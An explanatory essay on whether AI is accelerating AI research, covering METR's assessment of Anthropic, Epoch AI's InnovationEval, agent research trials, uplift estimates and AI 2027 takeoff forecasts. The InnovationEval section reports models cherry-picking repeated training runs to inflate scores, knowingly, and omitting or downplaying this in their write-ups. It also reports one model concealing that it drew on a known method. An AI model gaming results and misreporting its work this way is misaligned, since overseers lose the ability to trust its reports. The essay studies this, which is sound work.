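METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series tracking algorithmic progress, which matters most for the software loop. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no recent change. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. Even in the nanoGPT contest, where people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI's five credited contributions account for a fairly small share of the progress.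 Improvements in the contest have come regularly since September 2025, after months with few, and METR can't rule out that some involved undisclosed use of AI.

METR calls the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling because a January study by other researchers reported new records on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Some of these tasks may be harder for AI, or people may have spent less on them than on security flaws. Secrecy is another possible explanation, since AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic also limits how much its public Claude Fable 5 helps develop frontier language models. The public series could therefore show no acceleration even if research inside the companies sped up.

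## Testing how much AI research AI can do alone

Outsiders can't tell from public records how much research AI does inside the companies, but they can give an AI a research problem and see how far it gets without help. This tests the software loop more directly than a trend in benchmark scores does, because an AI that does every task well but can't choose the next one still needs a person in every round of the loop.

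### The stages of a project

A machine-learning project has roughly six stages: choosing a question, designing experiments to answer it, writing the code, running the experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. Epoch AI has drafted a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but six stages are enough to show where AI is strong and weak.

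AI is strongest at coding and running experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI is less reliable when something breaks in an unfamiliar way. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

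Agents can also design experiments if someone else sets the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

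AI is probably weakest at choosing the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty. The kind of research also depended on the one or two sentences describing the research area, so people still had some influence on the choice of question.

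There is less evidence on interpreting results and deciding what comes next. Anthropic found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, but the trend gives some support to the view that AI will acquire research judgement. The test doesn't show that Claude already has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when they had chosen badly.

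### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests every stage of AI research except choosing the question. The agent has to invent a training method that works as well as a method people recently published, which it has never seen.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model training on coding problems usually learns only whether each attempt passed, which doesn't show what went wrong in a long attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included, and training moves its original predictions towards the ones it makes with the feedback. SDPO doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

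GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch AI measured their gains as a share of SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, apparently by copying older methods. But its method slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, which may be partly because Anthropic limits the model's help with frontier AI research.

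Both models made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten such runs will score on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A company using such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time they saved.

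Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their results are hard to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Its score is therefore mostly evidence of memory, and only weak evidence about whether Astra could have invented the method.

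The newer models' failures are easier to interpret because the models had the right method but had trouble making it work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still couldn't match the original result.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, which was worth publishing because it succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method also fail. To measure how far AI lags behind people, Epoch AI would need to know what human researchers achieve with the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

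### Two unpublished questions

An AI can't have learned the answer from its training data if the answer isn't public yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

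Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to run the model, additional GPU credit and full web access. The original papers' authors then graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but didn't help with the research. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected worse, predicting before the runs that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

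The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the detector couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed experiments.

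Better feedback might not have helped the agents. Each could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This time the agent used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

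Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have favoured their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias could have lowered the scores by a point or two, but it probably doesn't explain why they were this low. A more serious limitation is that the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have led them to submit weak negative results.

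Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering, while Epoch AI found that models struggled to carry out an idea they already knew. Both findings can be true, because an experiment can run without errors and still not give an idea a fair chance. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, which works, after a few bad results, much as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study abandoned their best ideas. In both cases the agents seem not to have known how much evidence it takes to reject an idea.

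### Anthropic's measure of AI-led work

Anthropic's records give a more favourable picture. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method in more detail.

The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the automation levels for self-driving cars. At level 0, people do the work without AI, and at level 5, AI does it without people. Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By August, more than 90% of the work was at or above the level where people and AI collaborate, but none was at level 5.

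The share rose from about 1% to 26% in about half a year. IT之家 puts it at under 1% in February, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. Both could be right if the share reached 1% around March.

To get the figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. This prevents a model from grading its own report, but the two copies may make the same mistakes. For example, both might overlook a correction that an engineer made in conversation, and the task would then be rated as AI-led. Staff could measure such errors by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so that they can monitor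 measures like this one.

The speed of the rise also depends on where the threshold for AI-led work is set. If many tasks were just below level 4 in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all to level 4 within months. If Anthropic used the same grader and criteria throughout, the increase is probably real, because a lenient grader would have been lenient in the spring too. But it doesn't show that Claude became 26 times better at research.

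The measure also gives little information about who chooses the work. An engineer can decide that a task is worth doing, hand it to Claude, check the result and still count the task as AI-led. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck on what the agents produced. Hiring managers had begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation. People at Anthropic seem to be moving into the stages where AI performs worst in the outside tests.

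### Clark's case for full automation

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may not need much originality to take over the rest of AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), published in May, he gave a 60% or higher chance that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning that an AI could plausibly build its own successor. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a model well short of the frontier might train its successor within a year or two.

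Clark's first premise is that AI can already do most of the engineering. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a paper's published results using its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. AI was further behind human researchers on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to turn a raw language model into a useful one. The best agents scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by researchers at AI companies.

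His second premise is that AI advances mostly through routine work. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. New ideas like the transformer are rare. If both premises hold, a fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

The benchmarks support the first premise better than the conclusion. Each gives the AI a predefined task and a clear score, whereas real research often begins without either. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could do nearly all of a project's smaller tasks, but the project still failed. Clark accepts part of this objection, writing that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. In a reply in his newsletter, Import AI, he also calls the evidence on paradigm-shifting insights thin. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have since weakened that doubt, though proofs are much easier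 to check than training methods.

The second premise is harder to test from outside the AI companies. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents that can't write a good conference paper might still automate most of that progress. A company could find out by counting how many of its largest past improvements began with a target that an agent could have pursued alone.

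### A test that separates execution from judgement

A failed project doesn't show whether the AI chose the wrong experiments or carried out the right ones badly. A better test would assign the two jobs separately, giving four kinds of team:

| | People carry out the work | AI carries out the work |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Team A | Team B |
| **AI decides** | Team C | Team D |

All the teams would work on the same few dozen unpublished questions, with the same starting code, computing budget and deadline. The decision-maker would design the experiments, interpret the results and choose when to change course or stop. Whoever carries out the work would follow written instructions and return the raw results without changing the plan. Stopping would count as a legitimate outcome, so no team would need to present a failure as a finding.

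An editor would then rewrite the reports in a uniform style, and outside experts would grade them without knowing which team produced them. Someone outside the team would repeat the training for any claimed improvement with fresh random settings. This would catch the kind of score inflation that Epoch AI found.

If team B did as well as team A but team C did worse, AI could carry out research but not direct it. If team C did well and team B did badly, AI's weakness would be in carrying out the research. A takeoff without human involvement depends on how well team D does, and team D might do worse than both B and C because nobody would be there to catch the mistakes that people correct in mixed teams.

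This would be expensive because people would have to carry out or direct most of the projects. A cheaper version could improve on Anthropic's test of next steps by picking decision points at random from finished projects, rather than only the moments when someone went wrong. An AI and a researcher new to the project would each propose the next experiment, and a company would run both to see which choice was better, without needing another model to judge. But this tests single decisions, and an AI that usually picks a good next step might still fail to notice that a whole project should be abandoned.

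In either version, the company should record how many hours people spend making decisions, because those hours limit how many projects each person can direct, however fast the AI works. A researcher who spends two hours a week directing each project can direct about twenty at once, but only two or three if each takes two days a week.

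## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

A company can hand most of its coding to AI without improving its models any faster, for instance if the extra experiments all have to wait for the same chips. So when people at an AI company say that AI makes them four times faster, it matters whether they mean labour uplift or the pace of progress. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a researcher or engineer. The pace of progress is how quickly the models improve, relative to a stated earlier period. A labour uplift of four may only double the pace of progress, or increase it by less. Estimates for 2026 range from 1.1 to 12, partly because they measure different things and partly because some methods are much weaker than others.

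### Self-reports

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Some of the developers' extra time may have gone into repairing code that looked finished.

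The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because the models date from early 2025 and some of the developers had little experience with AI. But it shows that people can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. METR couldn't run the same kind of trial in 2026 because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. A trial limited to those who agreed would leave out many of the people who gain most, so it would probably understate the effect.

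METR (2026) published a survey in May that asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. These can differ because someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours is twelve times faster at making charts, but may use that speed to make extra charts of little value. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, around the time of the trial that found a slowdown. The trial studied different people with different jobs, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but METR also sees tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as they reported.

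Staff at AI companies report larger gains. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, thought a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

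By October, the self-reported figure had reached 12. It comes from informal Slack polls in which the company's staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work.

### Code volume

Code records can help estimate the speedup without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code into the company's shared software per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what labour uplift the increase implies.

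Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of the model, the uplift is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If β is one half, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers move time from coding to other work. AI must then have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for total code output to rise eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, researchers spend 83% of their time on coding. AI then needs to have made each hour only 4.8 times as productive, and the uplift is 2.9.

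The model assumes that researchers can find a use for more code. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, and coding took up half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the total amount of code. An eightfold increase in code means either that researchers now get value from much more code per project, or that much of the new code is of little use.

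The estimate depends more on the inputs than on the elasticity. Kwa set β to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable. A β of 0.3 gives an uplift of only 1.9. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI as without it. Dividing by a rough central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

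Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks these problems could add up. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value, there is only about two and a half times as much real code, which gives an uplift of 1.6. On wordiness, Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a change in style can't explain much of the later increase. This answers the point about wordiness well but the point about useless code less well, because people have more reason to write things they don't need as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, assuming no help from AI outside coding.

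Even a perfect measure of useful code would not show how quickly the models improve. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than those figures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest public evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one, but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took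 no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The Associated Press wrote that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. That wording replaces the nineteen-month average with a single point in time and omits the restriction to well-specified tasks.

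The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models, and METR dated each one by when most employees got access to it. Their scores make a lasting change more likely, whereas the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

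The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A composite index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed, which determines how much a gain at the top of the scale counts relative to one lower down. When METR changed this assumption, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

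METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Two outside readers questioned the shape of the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, it is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. If so, the average over the year hides the fact that the speedup was still growing.

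The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, suggests a more damaging explanation. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. The pace of the industry's best models hasn't doubled twice, as one might expect if reasoning training and AI assistance had each doubled it.

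After its break in 2024, OpenAI's progress followed a roughly straight line. If Anthropic is repeating that history, its new slope should stay at about twice the old one, whereas if AI assistance is the cause of the speedup, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve. A year of data with large errors on every point isn't yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

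METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI was causing most of it, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

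The 80% is a share of the extra speed, so it doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. To get the effect of AI alone from METR's figures:

1. The measured pace is 1.9 times the old one, so the extra speed is 0.9.
2. AI accounts for 80% of that, which is 0.72.
3. Adding this to the old pace of 1 gives 1.72, or about 1.7.

The other causes supply the remaining 0.18. This assumes the causes add together. If they multiply instead, AI's factor is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7. The result is still uncertain because both inputs are uncertain. The table shows the AI-caused factor for other measured paces, and for an AI share of one half, the lowest share that could still border on a majority.

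| Measured pace | AI causes 50% of the extra speed | AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The acceleration so far has come mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers described "signs of life." *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears on the worry that experiments will run short of compute, but Anthropic removed the details.

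### The redactions

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's table of the missing material lists important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also largely missing. Outsiders can therefore examine and dispute the 1.9 figure, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust.

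Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's concern that the details would help competitors is plausible, since a method that speeds up research would be valuable to a rival. The same concern would also apply to almost any evidence strong enough to settle how much AI speeds up AI research.

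The hidden evidence may be less decisive than readers would assume. METR writes that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Some facts about the process also affect how far to trust the result. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and says it could lose some of that access if it criticises redactions.

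METR lists ways its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The true acceleration could be higher if full automation is closer than it seems. It could be lower if causes other than AI matter more, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. The index includes only tasks with gradable answers, and models might improve twice as fast at those without improving as quickly at choosing research questions.

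### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026, in which the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

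Anthropic's statements moved quickly towards the threshold. In April, it wrote in the documentation for Mythos Preview that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Its August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. In early November, it wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

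METR read the private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording didn't show how close to two the company thought it was.

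METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had complained that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In August, the two disagreed about whether such an acceleration had happened.

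Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Whether it had depends on how one reads the policy. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, as Anthropic's wording in April implied, METR's central estimate of AI's own factor, about 1.7, is too low. If total progress has to double and AI only has to be the main reason, the estimate of 1.9 for total progress is close enough to two, given the margin of error.

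The baseline is also open to dispute. The policy compares the present with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had a faster stretch before or during that period, the ratio under the policy is lower than 1.9. But if AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, METR's baseline includes part of its effect, which makes 1.9 too low. A single-number threshold therefore needs a baseline with dates set in advance.

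### From the pace of progress to labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimates this labour uplift in three steps and gets about 10.

The first step separates algorithms from chips, which together determine effective compute. Training compute has kept growing at its usual rate, so all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If they supplied a share s of earlier progress, and the overall pace is now P, they must be improving faster by a factor of

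1 + (P − 1) / s

With P at 2, the factor is 3 if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. METR's finding on training compute supports this step. The weaker assumption is that points on the AECI track effective compute. If Anthropic's recent training has improved its models especially on benchmark-like tasks, the index could rise twice as fast without algorithms improving that much.

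The second step separates people from experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important. Progress in algorithms is then proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling it takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. With the formula for research effort given earlier, where σ measures how easily labour can replace compute, other assumptions give different results:

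| How labour and experiment compute combine | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times faster | 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Equally important (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour slightly more important (exponent of 0.55) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Easier to substitute (σ = 2), equal weights | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Harder to substitute (σ = 0.5), compute has a weight of a tenth | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Harder to substitute (σ = 0.5), equal weights | impossible | impossible |

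In the last row, no amount of labour can quite double research effort while compute stays on its old path. So if METR is right that the pace has nearly doubled and that AI is the main cause, experiments can't be as tight a constraint as that row assumes. This is modest evidence against the most pessimistic view of compute bottlenecks. It is weakened by the fact that AI also makes training code run faster, so the same chips can run more experiments, which raises the pace without any extra labour.

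The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs more labour just to maintain the same rate of improvement. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from between 4 and 9 to perhaps 10, and calls it very uncertain.

Suppose algorithms normally double in efficiency every 4.5 months, and each doubling raises the research effort needed for further progress by about a third, as with the β of 0.4 in the earlier example. Because progress rises only with the square root of labour, each doubling raises the labour needed by about three-quarters. After 4.5 months at 2.5 times the usual rate, there have been 1.5 extra doublings, and the labour uplift needed to maintain that rate has risen from about 6 to about 14. After nine months it would be 33. An uplift of 10 therefore implies that the acceleration is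 only a few months old, that ideas are getting harder to find quite slowly, or that one of the earlier steps overestimated the labour needed.

Greenblatt's rival conversion gives a much lower figure. As Kwa applies it, the overall pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so doubling the pace takes an uplift of only 3.5. The exponent is close to Cotra's, and the figures differ mostly because this version skips the first step and treats the whole pace as depending on researchers' labour. Cotra's treatment seems better for an index of model capability, because part of every model's improvement comes from larger training runs, and working faster does not make those runs larger.

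Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 fits well with the figure of 12 from Anthropic's Slack polls. But METR regarded those polls as very loose evidence, and the calculation can produce anything from 3 to 33, so it would fit many different poll results. The result is also much lower if the calculation starts from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. With an AI share of 80%, AI's own factor is then 1.3, and the first two steps give an uplift of only 2 to 3. That is close to Kwa's estimate from code, although his estimate is for the second quarter and Anthropic's models have improved since.

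The same conversion limits what further gains in labour can do on their own. Suppose an uplift of 10 corresponds to twice the old pace, and algorithms supplied two-thirds of progress at the old pace. If better AI then doubled the uplift to 20 overnight, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast as they did just before the doubling, and overall progress would rise from 2 to about 2.7 times the old pace.

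## Turning the measurements into a date

To turn a measured speed-up into a date, forecasters have to assume how the speed-up will change. Takeoff forecasts usually estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all of a company's coding, and then how fast it will go from there to superintelligence. Forecasters have years of benchmark data for the first estimate, but nobody has observed the period covered by the second. AI that speeds up research before the milestone also brings the milestone forward, so a mistake about this feedback loop affects both estimates.

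### How *AI 2027* got its dates

The first milestone in *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that a company could use to run 30 agents for every research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The group's later forecasts replaced this milestone with the Automated Coder, which is somewhat less strict.

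Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons, using the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 15 minutes in March 2025, and their median estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work, or 250 hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months each, the doublings take 45 months and end in December 2028. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 29 months and end in August 2027. Lifland gave the second pattern a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%. In the full calculation, they also allowed time to make the coder fast and cheap, and assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

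The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks for AI. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed when AI would match the best people on it, then added months for each way real work is harder, such as handling huge codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland's medians from the two methods were 2027 and 2028, and Jurkovic's were both 2027. After allowing for what the models left out, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

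For the second stage, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more training compute, and then how much AI would speed up that work.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Model's median date | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human-only time to the next milestone |
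|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

In the first step, four years of human work would take about ten months at a constant speed-up of 5, or about two months at 25. In the simulation, the speed-up rises during the step, and there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Its median for the step is about four months.

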